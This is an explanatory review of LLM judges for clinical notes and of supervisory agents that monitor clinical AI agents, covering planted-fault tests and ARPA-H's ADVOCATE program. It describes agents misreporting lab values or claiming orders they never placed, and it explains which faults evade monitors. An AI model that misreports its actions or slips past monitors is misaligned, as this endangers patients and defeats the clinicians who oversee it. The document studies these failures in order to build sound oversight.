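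In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) at Stanford gave their judges a narrower task. For each of 30 hospital stays, physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. A jury of ten models then voted on whether each fact appeared in 60 summaries written by two AI systems. The jury's kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81 for one system's summaries and 0.75 for the other's. On the first set, a single physician's kappa against the other six averaged 0.67. The margins of error are wide because there were only 90 facts per system, so the safest reading is that the jury did this task about as well as one physician.

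### Why high agreement can hide rare, dangerous errors

Kappa compares the agreement that researchers observed, $p_o$, with the agreement they would expect by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the Mayo study, the physicians rated 72.2% of answers sound and the judge rated 71.1% sound. Two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree 59.4% of the time. The judge and the physicians agreed on whether an answer was sound or faulty 93.4% of the time, so kappa was (0.934 − 0.594) / (1 − 0.594), or 0.84.

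Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a judge that passes everything scores poorly. But kappa gives every fault the same weight. If 200 of 1,000 notes have a trivial fault and 10 others have a dangerous one, a judge that flags only the 200 notes with trivial faults agrees with the physicians on 990 notes, and its kappa is 0.97. An intraclass correlation has a similar weakness, because a missing allergy might lower a summary's thoroughness score by a point or two and leave its scores on the other eight parts of the rubric unchanged.

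Small test sets make this worse. If one summary in 100 contained a dangerous error, a set of 40 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none. The Mayo test was much larger, but its faulty answers included some that were merely incomplete, some where the chatbot found no information, and some that needlessly advised emergency care. The judge's 90.2% sensitivity therefore applies to faults of all kinds, and dangerous advice may be easier or harder to catch. Faults were also common, at 28% of answers. If only 1% were faulty, the judge's positive predictive value would fall from 87% to about 14%.

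The Stanford jury avoids some of these problems because physicians chose facts that mattered. But Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when a fourth important fact is missing.

### Judges of German hospital texts

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six open-weight models because a hospital can run these on its own computers, and European data protection law restricts sending patients' information to outside companies. The texts came from University Hospital Essen and included summaries of reports and nursing records, discharge summaries, and letters to cancer patients. Experts in the relevant specialty supplied the reference standard.

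For the letters, the judges had to flag passages containing errors. This comes closer to testing for dangerous faults than any of the agreement studies above. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful content, depending on the model and the prompt. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, scoring 0.517 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with a median of about 0.84 across the judges. A hospital that chose its judge by agreement would therefore have rejected the one that missed the fewest harmful errors. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering was right in a larger share of its flags, but with the same prompt it caught only 62% of the errors.

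The judges did worst at comparing two texts. Each judge read pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 17% to 34% of pairs, and the judges tended to favor the machine-written summary. Pakull and colleagues also calculated that if a judge replaced a hospital's experts, it would change 57.2% of the scores and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons, and miss 10.2% of clinical errors. The last figure appears to describe the most sensitive judge, so the other judges would miss more.

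The Essen results conflict with Croxford and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. On the nursing summaries, most judges' scores were about as close to the experts' consensus as an individual expert's were. The models were also smaller than the best commercial ones, and earlier research had found judges less consistent outside English. But the Essen results do undermine the idea that a good score on one task carries over to another, because no combination of model and prompt was reliable across all three forms of judging.

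### Errors in three commercial scribes

How many errors a judge of scribe notes has to catch depends on how often scribes make them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were a mix of recordings of clinicians with actors, simulated American visits, and scenarios the team wrote, so no real patients took part. The team works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

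The team used language models to count the errors. One model reviewed the notes twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. Of the notes, 31.3% contained at least one of these verified failures. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply names and dates, and the figure falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. Many of the remaining failures involved allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

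Clinicians who checked samples of the 618 findings mostly upheld them. A physician on the team, who did not know which items the models had accepted, confirmed 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other part in the study confirmed 12 of 12. However, the physician thought all nine rejected items in the sample were real failures, which suggests the models applied a strict standard.

The count depended heavily on that standard. When the team had the same model review a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79.0% of the possible errors instead of 9.3%. The share of notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97% across the standards the team tried. The 31.3% rate comes from one strict set of instructions, so a buyer can't compare it with a figure another team obtained with a different judge. As with the hemorrhage labels in the previous section, a hospital that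 tracks its scribe's error rate over time has to keep the judge and its instructions fixed.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that models counted in the census, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors that human reviewers found in four earlier studies. The scribes and the reviewers' standards may have differed between studies. The models may also have been bad at finding omissions.

### Why judges miss what is absent

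A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested that possibility directly. The test required notes with a known gap. Existing notes were unsuitable because, when models compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The team therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, corrected the reference note to match, and made copies of the corrected note with one error each. In 293 pairs of corrected note and copy, they had removed a fact from the copy, and in 202 they had added or altered one.

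Paired discrimination measures how well a judge tells a faulty note from its otherwise identical sound twin. If the judge gives the faulty note the lower score in W of N pairs and ties the two in T pairs, then

$$D=\frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

One of the judges gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and tied the two notes in 63%. With ties counted as half, its paired discrimination was 0.585 (0.27 + 0.63/2), on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

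The team built eight judges by varying three choices: whether the rubric covered only unsupported statements or missing information too, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score out of 10, and whether the team asked it once or eight times. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. In the example above, such a judge would usually mark the note down for the wrong dose of ramipril but would do little better than chance at catching the missing allergy.

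Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one note and no error-free version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one. Two judges that gave verdicts and were told to check for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of notes without one.

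Fox and colleagues think judges miss omissions because an omission gives them nothing to check. A judge can look for a stated dose of 5 mg in the transcript, but an allergy left out of the note gives it no text to look up, and asking "is anything missing?" does not tell it where to start. They draw on AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which language models spotted insertions in a document well and deletions far worse. AbsenceBench attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each piece of text to the others, since a gap contains no text to attend to. Inserting a marker wherever something was missing recovered much of the lost performance. A monitor can't do this, because it would have to know where the gaps were.

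If this explanation is right, asking the question differently should not help much, and it didn't. Rewording the prompt, taking repeated votes, and using software to rewrite the prompt automatically mostly raised or lowered the rates of correct flags and false alarms together, or improved the judge too little to make it usable.

Studies of other kinds of text have also found that model judges are weaker at assessing missing content. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five models assessed 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models matched clinicians' labels 95% of the time on inappropriate content and 68% of the time on missing content. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which compared AI answers to questions about eye conditions, a judge's agreement (kappa) with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 for accuracy and 0.436 for completeness. Part of that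 gap comes from the criterion itself, because the ophthalmologist and a trainee also agreed less about completeness (0.572) than about accuracy. At Essen, by contrast, most judges scored the thoroughness of report summaries about as accurately as the experts did. But when most summaries are thorough, a judge can achieve this by giving high marks, even if it can't identify missing facts.

How well a judge detects omissions also depends on the model. Most of Fox and colleagues' results come from one OpenAI model that answered without reasoning first, a setting they chose to match the cost and speed that hospitals and vendors would want. When they let one of the judges reason at length, its paired discrimination on a subset of the omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge built on Google's Gemini flagged about 20% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate below 4%. It still did far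 better on added and altered content, so a newer model may reduce the weakness on omissions without eliminating it.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy is to turn the question about absence into questions about presence. Fox and colleagues' pipeline does this in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 on average.
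2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. For each fact, a judge answers whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the patient with the cough, the list would include the reaction to penicillin, and the judge would search the note for it and find no mention. Unlike the open question, the list gives the judge a specific item to look for.

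The list accounts for only part of the benefit. Giving it to an ordinary judge but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination from 0.570 to 0.634, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because one missing fact barely lowers the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small to support a useful cutoff. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

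The team also found a cheaper method, largely by accident. The prompt-rewriting software had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and then check them in a single request. This prompt did poorly until the team gave the judge enough room to reason through the list.

| Judge | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | What a flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
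| Best open-ended judge, score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Best open-ended judge, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | A verdict |
| Four-step pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single request that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |

The pipeline cost about 45 cents a note and the single request about 5 cents. Both did better on omissions the team had graded critical, with the pipeline catching 39.7% of them and the single request 58.9%.

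That is an improvement, but both methods still miss most omissions, so a pass from either is weak evidence that a note is complete. If 154 notes in 1,000 have an omission, as in the census, the pipeline would flag 38 of them and 23 clean notes at the rates in the table. Of the 939 notes it passed, 116 (12%) would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check. With the single request, the figure would be 11%.

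Both methods missed almost every case where a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such pairs, the pipeline flagged none and the single request flagged 4. Although the information is still in these notes, a reader could miss it, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. For example, a doctor who checks only the allergies section would not see a warning in the last line of the plan.

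The rates also changed when the team ran both methods on 261 of the real scribe notes from the census. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes in which no failure had been found in the census. The single request flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of those false alarms were probably real omissions that the census excluded because its criteria were too strict. With a new cutoff, the single request flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the cutoff on its own notes, after clinicians had checked a sample of them.

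Composo stands to gain from a finding that ordinary judges fail and a better design helps. However, the team published its prompts, test pairs and verdicts, and the judge in Composo's own product did badly, with a paired discrimination of 0.518 on omissions. A more serious concern is that the pipeline and the test both begin the same way, by listing the facts in a transcript. A separate fact-checking recipe with different prompts did about as well as the pipeline in paired discrimination, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But no outside clinician has confirmed that a good note needed the missing facts, and a concise note can properly leave some things out.

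### Tasks that a judge can take on

The best-supported use of language models as judges is checking what a note contains. A hospital could have a model compare every scribe note with its transcript and flag altered doses, invented examinations and other unsupported statements for a person to review. There is also good evidence for fact-checking against a patient's record. VeriFact, a system that checks each statement in a hospital summary against the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences (Genovese and colleagues). Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling the 13,290 statements for that test, so few hospitals could do the same checks by hand.

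A judge can also check for specific facts that clinicians have listed in advance, as the Stanford jury did. For a scribe, every note could be checked against the same short list, such as allergies, medication changes and follow-up. This would probably catch more of the important omissions than a general question about completeness, but none of these studies tested it. A hospital that uses the four-step pipeline instead needs a second judge for invented content, because the pipeline checks only for missing facts and was poor at distinguishing notes with additions or alterations from their unaltered versions.

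The Mayo results support using a judge to screen a chatbot's answers against approved advice, at least where clinicians have first tested the judge on that chatbot. Judges may also be good enough to track average quality from month to month, if the model and the prompt stay the same.

The evidence does not support using a judge to certify that a note is complete, or to choose between two products without experts. Clinicians also need to read more than the flagged notes, because the better of the two methods in the table would fail to flag nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. They need to compare a random sample of the unflagged notes with the transcripts.

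## Supervisory agents that check what clinical agents do

An AI scribe's draft takes effect only after a clinician signs it, and a judge can check every statement in it against the transcript. An AI agent that orders drugs and tests is harder to check. Its final answer may be a single line, such as "magnesium replacement ordered", which can be correct even if the agent skipped a required blood test. Researchers have therefore begun to design supervisory agents, which are AI agents that check the recommendations and actions of other AI agents while those agents are in use.

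### The record of an agent's work

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's task: its reasoning, its tool calls, the data returned and its final answer. Suppose a doctor tells an agent to check a patient's magnesium and, if it is low, to order a replacement dose from the hospital's dosing table. A sound trajectory might look like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
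| 1 | The latest magnesium result is needed. | Look up magnesium, patient 4471 | 1.2 mg/dL, today at 06:10 |
| 2 | The level is low, and the table gives 2 g. | Order magnesium sulfate, 2 g into a vein, patient 4471 | Order received |
| 3 | The task is complete. | None | None |

The final answer is "Magnesium replacement ordered."

If the agent skips step 1, it orders the same 2 g of magnesium without checking the patient's level, and its final answer is identical. This patient comes to no harm because the level happened to be low. But an agent that works this way will eventually give magnesium to someone who already has enough, which is dangerous if that person's kidneys cannot clear it.

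### Planting faults in sound trajectories

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice this kind of fault, using MedAgentBench, a simulated health record system with 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Only three of the tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium and potassium.

Two AI agents attempted every task twice. A run counted as sound only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program, the rule checker, which inspected each step. Some tasks, mostly those with medication orders, had no suitable run, so Ghafouri scripted a correct one. This produced 193 sound runs, 137 from agents and 56 scripted.

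Ghafouri then made 416 copies and planted one fault in each, drawn from eight kinds. In four of the kinds, the agent acted on the wrong patient, got a dose wrong by a factor of ten, used the wrong unit, or used the wrong code for a test, drug or referral. In the other four, it ignored a laboratory result, skipped a required laboratory check, reported a value that contradicted the record, or claimed to have placed an order that it never submitted.

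Six open-weight language models judged all the trajectories, one at a time. Ghafouri varied how much the judges could see, using four levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a judge saw only the task and the final answer. The second level added the agent's tool calls, the third added the data the record system returned, and the fourth added the agent's reasoning.

The main measure was paired discrimination, but with a different formula from the one in the previous section. Take n pairs, each made of a faulty trajectory and its sound twin. If a judge flags only the faulty one in $b_{10}$ pairs and only the sound one in $b_{01}$ pairs, then

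$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

A judge that flags only the faulty trajectory in 60 of 100 pairs and only the sound one in 5 scores Δ = 0.55. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything also scores 0, because it never distinguishes between the two trajectories in a pair. For yes-or-no verdicts, adding 1 to Δ and halving the result converts it to the earlier scale, on which guessing scored 0.5.

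### What a judge has to see

These are averages for the six judges when Ghafouri told them to examine each step for errors:

| Evidence given to the judge | Discrimination, fault left the answer unchanged | Discrimination, fault changed the answer | Sound trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus data returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
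| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first figure in the table follows from logic. If a fault leaves the answer unchanged, a judge given only the task and the answer receives the same text for the faulty trajectory as for the matching sound one. However capable the model, it is therefore equally likely to flag either, and any difference in how often it flags them is due to chance.

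The judges did just as badly when the fault had changed the answer, because they had no data to compare the answer with. They also raised many false alarms, flagging 56% of the sound trajectories on the answer alone when asked for a general assessment instead of a step-by-step one.

That suspicion could easily be mistaken for vigilance. Ghafouri graded each fault by its potential harm, and 12 of the 416 received the top grade, which covers permanent harm and death. Judges given only the answer and the general instruction flagged 89% of these. But all 12 were types of fault that never changed the final answer, so the judges had no more reason to flag them than to flag the matching versions without faults. If a vendor reported only the 89%, it would look impressive but would not show that the judges could detect these faults.

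The data returned by the record system made the biggest difference to false alarms. A judge given only the tool calls can identify that the agent looked up a magnesium level and ordered 2 g, but it cannot assess whether 2 g was the right dose. Overall discrimination rose by 0.39 when Ghafouri added the data, and reached 0.75 with the full trajectory.

Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but a fluent explanation built around a wrong number may have made the number more believable. The wording of the judges' instructions mattered less than the evidence, changing discrimination by at most 0.10.

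### The faults that judges missed

When given the full trajectory, the judges were good at spotting wrong patients, doses, units and codes, with discrimination between 0.83 and 0.93 for each kind of error. They were weaker at spotting missing steps and misuse of clinical evidence, with discrimination between 0.45 and 0.74.

The judges flagged 95% of the trajectories with a skipped laboratory check, a much higher detection rate than judges achieved for omissions in notes, probably because the task usually makes clear which check it requires. But discrimination on these faults was no higher than 0.74, which means the judges also flagged at least a fifth of the matching trajectories that had no fault. Some of their apparent success therefore came from a general tendency to flag this kind of order.

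Misreported values were the hardest to catch, with discrimination of only 0.45. Ghafouri read the judge's explanations for 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts. In nine of them, the judge had identified that the reported value contradicted the record. A fixed rule to flag any contradicted value would have caught those nine.

MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, was a worse judge than the general model, scoring 0.73 against 0.81. It failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges flagged all nine. Nine cases are too few to conclude that medical tuning makes models worse judges, but they do show that a hospital shouldn't assume a medical model is safer.

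Ghafouri also calculated that if 1% of trajectories were faulty, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty. The judge with the best discrimination doesn't always waste the least staff time. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B scored only 0.69 and missed 29% of the faults, but it flagged just 1% of sound trajectories, so a larger share of its warnings would be correct. The judges' stated confidence didn't help sort the warnings. Ghafouri had asked for the probability that a trajectory was unsafe, and many judges gave a high number alongside a verdict of "safe".

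### Combining rules with judges

Combining all six judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to 0.85, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. Adding the rule checker, which compares each step with the health record and needs no language model, helped much more because it missed different problems.

| Planted fault | Number | Caught by benchmark's grader | Caught by rule checker | Caught by majority of judges |
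|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tenfold dose error | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
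| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader's apparent strength depends on comparing results with reference answers, which no hospital has for a live patient. It also accepted all 38 trajectories with a skipped check. The rule checker caught every skipped check but none of the wrong codes. Letting either the rule checker or a majority of judges flag a trajectory caught 97% of the faults without reference answers. Together, the two methods caught every fault of the other seven kinds, so the remaining 3% must all be misreported values. About one misreported value in five therefore went undetected.

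The 97% figure gives little indication of how many false alarms the combination would raise. Ghafouri had selected the sound trajectories partly because they passed the rule checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. It would raise some in a hospital, because doctors depart from protocol for good reasons. The same person also wrote the rules and chose the faults, which may make the checker look more effective than it is.

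The test was also easier than supervising agents in a hospital, because the simulated system acknowledged orders but never carried them out, the tasks were short, and each faulty trajectory had exactly one error. Real agents may make several related mistakes, or make them gradually over weeks of managing a patient. Of the 34 sound trajectories with medication orders, 32 were scripted, so the dose results are weak evidence of how real agents go wrong. Fixed rules assigned the harm levels, and no clinician reviewed them. But the judges were open-weight models from 2025, and the best current models would probably do better when they are given the evidence they need.

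Ghafouri also looked for hidden errors that nobody had planted. Of 587 agent runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, the rule checker flagged nine (1.5%). In each of these runs, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US health department, is funding a supervisory agent meant for use with real patients. The supervisory agent is part of ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation), a program ARPA-H launched in January 2026. The program aims to produce the first clinical AI agent with FDA authorization, which would look after people with heart failure between visits, answer their questions, change their prescriptions and call in a clinician when necessary.

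In September 2026, ARPA-H named the teams. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are each building a clinical agent. Stanford University is building the supervisory agent, and Duke University and the health system Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their clinics. ARPA-H puts the cost at $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare* (Vuong, 2026) reports that Stanford's share is $14.9 million.

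The original call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), divides 39 months of work into 12 months for building prototypes, 12 for integrating and validating them, and 15 for studies in health systems. An independent evaluator tests the agents from month 9 and again from month 21, and ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. ARPA-H has since hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. The companies must submit their applications to the FDA within 24 months of signing their contracts.

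The supervisory agent would assess the risk, accuracy and uncertainty of each output of the clinical agent, and then either let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent could stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The supervisory agent must also work for diseases other than heart failure. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a Medical Device Development Tool, a status that would let other makers use it to monitor their own agents.

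ARPA-H says it wants the supervisory agent to move beyond the present arrangement, in which clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before they affect a patient. That would make missed errors more dangerous. If a judge overlooks an error in a scribe's note, a doctor still reads the note, but an order that the supervisory agent lets through may go straight to the patient. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, tells the same outlet that the supervisory agent will be harder to develop than the clinical agent.

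ARPA-H also tells applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers more automation in both agents. This is understandable, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. But the preference favors a supervisory agent that sends few cases to clinicians, and the simplest way for an agent to do that is to miss some of the cases clinicians should see.

### What each of Stanford's stages could catch

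Stanford's system, STEWARD, has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first is an outlier filter that, according to Vuong, checks whether the patient and the recommendation are comparable to clinical trial data. Where there are no such data, it uses past decisions and guidelines instead. The second screens the recommendation against rules, including checks of medical history, doses and drug interactions. The third is an auditing agent that investigates the case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim.

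Euan Ashley, one of the project's leaders, says that several treatments may be right for a patient, and that the team is concentrating on the smaller number of wrong ones. This approach suits an outlier filter, because a tenfold overdose and many unit errors would stand out from almost any set of past prescriptions. The filter would miss a skipped laboratory check, because the order itself is ordinary. It would also miss an ordinary dose ordered for the wrong patient if that patient also has heart failure. If the agent tells a patient that it has changed a prescription but never submits the change, the filter has no order to examine. The filter would also flag sound decisions about unusual patients. Those flags could be common, because trials often exclude people who are very old or have several diseases.

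The rule screen should do best on the faults that Ghafouri's checker caught every time: skipped checks, wrong doses, ignored results, and orders that the agent claimed to have placed but hadn't. To catch the missing orders, the screen has to compare what the agent told the patient with what it submitted. The screen is limited because someone has to think of each rule. Ghafouri's checker caught no wrong codes, and a supervisory agent meant for any disease will need far more rules than one for a simulation with ten types of task.

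The auditing agent most resembles Ghafouri's judges that were given the full trajectory. It could catch wrong codes and units even where nobody had written a rule for them. It would probably be weakest at catching misreported values, though requiring a reason for each claim may help. In the previous section, judges found more missing facts when they gave a separate verdict on each one. Checking every reported value against the record might help in a similar way, but nobody has tested this on agents.

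Misreported values matter a great deal for at least one of the three clinical agents, Atman's. Hodson (2026) explains in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that Atman's language model only reads records and talks to patients, while a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions. This is a sensible way to prevent strange orders, but the engine still depends on what the language model passes to it. If the record shows a potassium of 5.8, which is dangerously high for some heart drugs, but the model passes on 4.8, the engine could correctly apply its rules and raise the dose. An outlier filter would not flag the new dose, and neither would a rule screen that relied on the potassium value the agent reported. To catch the error, the supervisory agent has to fetch the potassium result from the record itself. ARPA-H's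 plan gives the supervisory team access to health records, and judging by Ghafouri's evidence, this access is more useful than seeing the clinical agent's reasoning.

How Stanford connects the stages may matter as much as how well each one works. Ghafouri's 97% is the share of faults that at least one of the two methods flagged. If the rule checker had sent only suspicious cases to the judges for a final decision, the system would have caught only the faults that both methods flagged, or about 61% based on the published totals (71% plus 87%, minus 97%). An escalating design saves money by sending few cases to the expensive stage, so the auditing agent never sees the faults that the cheap stages pass as normal. Stanford could miss fewer faults by letting each stage stop an action on its own and by sending the auditing agent a random share of the cases that the first two stages passed.

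ARPA-H also wants the supervisory agent to respond in under three seconds in the first phase and under one second in the next. An auditing agent that researches a case in depth is unlikely to finish in a second. The judge described in the previous section took 22 seconds to score each summary of a patient's records. Stanford will probably have to hold some actions while the audit runs, or let them proceed and audit them afterward. Delaying a change to a heart failure prescription by several minutes would do little harm, so holding the action seems better in that case.

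### Performance targets and the first tests

In its original call for proposals, ARPA-H set targets for the supervisory agent's "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" of more than 85% in the first phase and 95% in the second. The same targets apply to recognizing good treatment recommendations, quantifying hallucinations and determining uncertainty. For judging how urgent a case is and how risky an intervention would be, the targets are 90% and 97%. According to Apadula in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*, a later amendment narrowed the clinical agent's work to heart failure and gave automation more weight in the choice of teams. Apadula mentions no change to the targets.

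The targets are less demanding than they look. ARPA-H gives no formula for these percentages and expects the evaluator to help refine the metrics. If "accuracy" means the share of actions that the supervisory agent classifies correctly, an agent could meet the target without catching any serious errors. The second-phase target for clinical agents is a serious error rate below 3%. A supervisory agent that approved every action of a clinical agent meeting that target would be right about serious errors more than 97% of the time. Separate targets for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate would prevent such a supervisory agent from passing.

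By early December 2026, ARPA-H had published no test results for STEWARD, and Vuong describes the project as in its early stages. If the timetable runs from the September awards, the first independent evaluation should start in about June 2027, using synthetic patient data. ARPA-H had planned to choose among competing supervisory agents after that test, but it funded only Stanford's.

The later studies in health systems will randomly assign patients to the clinical agent or to usual care. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) leads a group that includes five large health systems and plans to evaluate both the clinical and the supervisory agents. These trials can show whether patients do better with the two agents together, but they can't distinguish a good supervisory agent from a lenient one paired with a clinical agent that rarely errs. To do that, evaluators could plant known faults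 in the clinical agents' trajectories in a test copy of the record system, as Ghafouri did, and count how many the supervisory agent stops.

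## When single flags amount to a safety signal

LLM judges and supervisory agents flag one note or one action at a time. A hospital that runs a judge on every scribe note may collect several hundred flags in a month, most of them false alarms, and must decide whether they point to a problem with the scribe. Drug regulators face a similar decision when they receive more reports of suspected side effects than they can examine individually, and their methods are a useful starting point.

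### What counts as a signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that seems likely enough to justify checking. A new aspect can be a change in how often a known side effect occurs, how severe it is or which patients get it. In clinical AI, a safety signal is evidence of a new or growing risk that warrants investigation. It usually comes from a pattern across flags, reports or measurements.

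The definition does not require proof. Regulators first validate a signal by checking that the evidence justifies further analysis, and only later assess whether the medicine is the cause. It may still have been right to raise a signal that they later refute.

The patient with the cough, whose scribe left her penicillin allergy out of the note, shows how a signal differs from several things that people confuse with it:

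- A flag is the judge's mark on the note, which may be a false alarm.
- An error is the missing allergy itself, whether or not anyone notices it.
- An incident is an event in the patient's care, such as another doctor relying on the note and prescribing penicillin. A pharmacist may still catch it in time.
- A harm is an injury to the patient, such as an allergic reaction.
- A safety signal is evidence about the scribe, such as a rise in missing allergies since its last update.

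A hospital can therefore have a safety signal before any patient is harmed, and harm to a patient is not necessarily a signal, since the cause may have nothing to do with the software.

### One catastrophic output

Suppose an AI agent orders ten times the correct dose of insulin. The hospital's monthly count of flags rises by one at most, so no statistical rule will detect the error. The error can still be a safety signal. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* notes that one report can be enough, and distinguishes such a signal from one that rests only on a disproportionate number of reports.

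The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page describes a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that medicines often cause. Staff give reports of these events special attention whatever the statistics show. A hospital could write a similar list for clinical AI, including tenfold overdoses and orders for the wrong patient, and investigate every case.

Investigators have to establish whether the error could happen again. With a drug, doctors can stop the treatment to see whether the reaction goes away, or restart it to see whether the reaction returns, though restarting it may be dangerous. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes safer equivalents for software. Investigators can try to reproduce the error, then remove or replace one component at a time to find the cause.

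The hospital could rerun the insulin order case 100 times in a test copy of the record system. If the overdose recurs three times, other patients are at risk. If it never recurs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is far too high for an insulin overdose. The test requires a saved copy of the original input and the exact version of the software.

### A month of flags

Most flags are less dramatic, and hospitals have to interpret them together. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3% checks all 10,000 notes that a scribe drafts in a month. If 1% of the notes are faulty, the judge flags 85 of the 100 faulty notes and 297 of the 9,900 sound ones, for a total of 382.

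If the fault rate doubles to 2%, the judge flags 170 faulty notes and 294 sound ones, for a total of 464. That total is only 21% higher than before, because most flags are false alarms and their number hardly changes.

Even so, the rise is easy to detect. The monthly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 19, so an increase of 82 is about 4.3 standard deviations. If the judge read a sample of only 500 notes, the expected count would rise from 19 to 23. That increase is less than one standard deviation, so the hospital would have no reason to notice it.

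The hospital can also estimate the fault rate itself. Flags come from faulty notes at the rate of the judge's sensitivity and from sound notes at its false-alarm rate, so

$$\text{flag rate}=\text{fault rate}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{fault rate})\times\text{false-alarm rate}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{fault rate}=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

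With 464 flags, the fault rate is (0.0464 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03), or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

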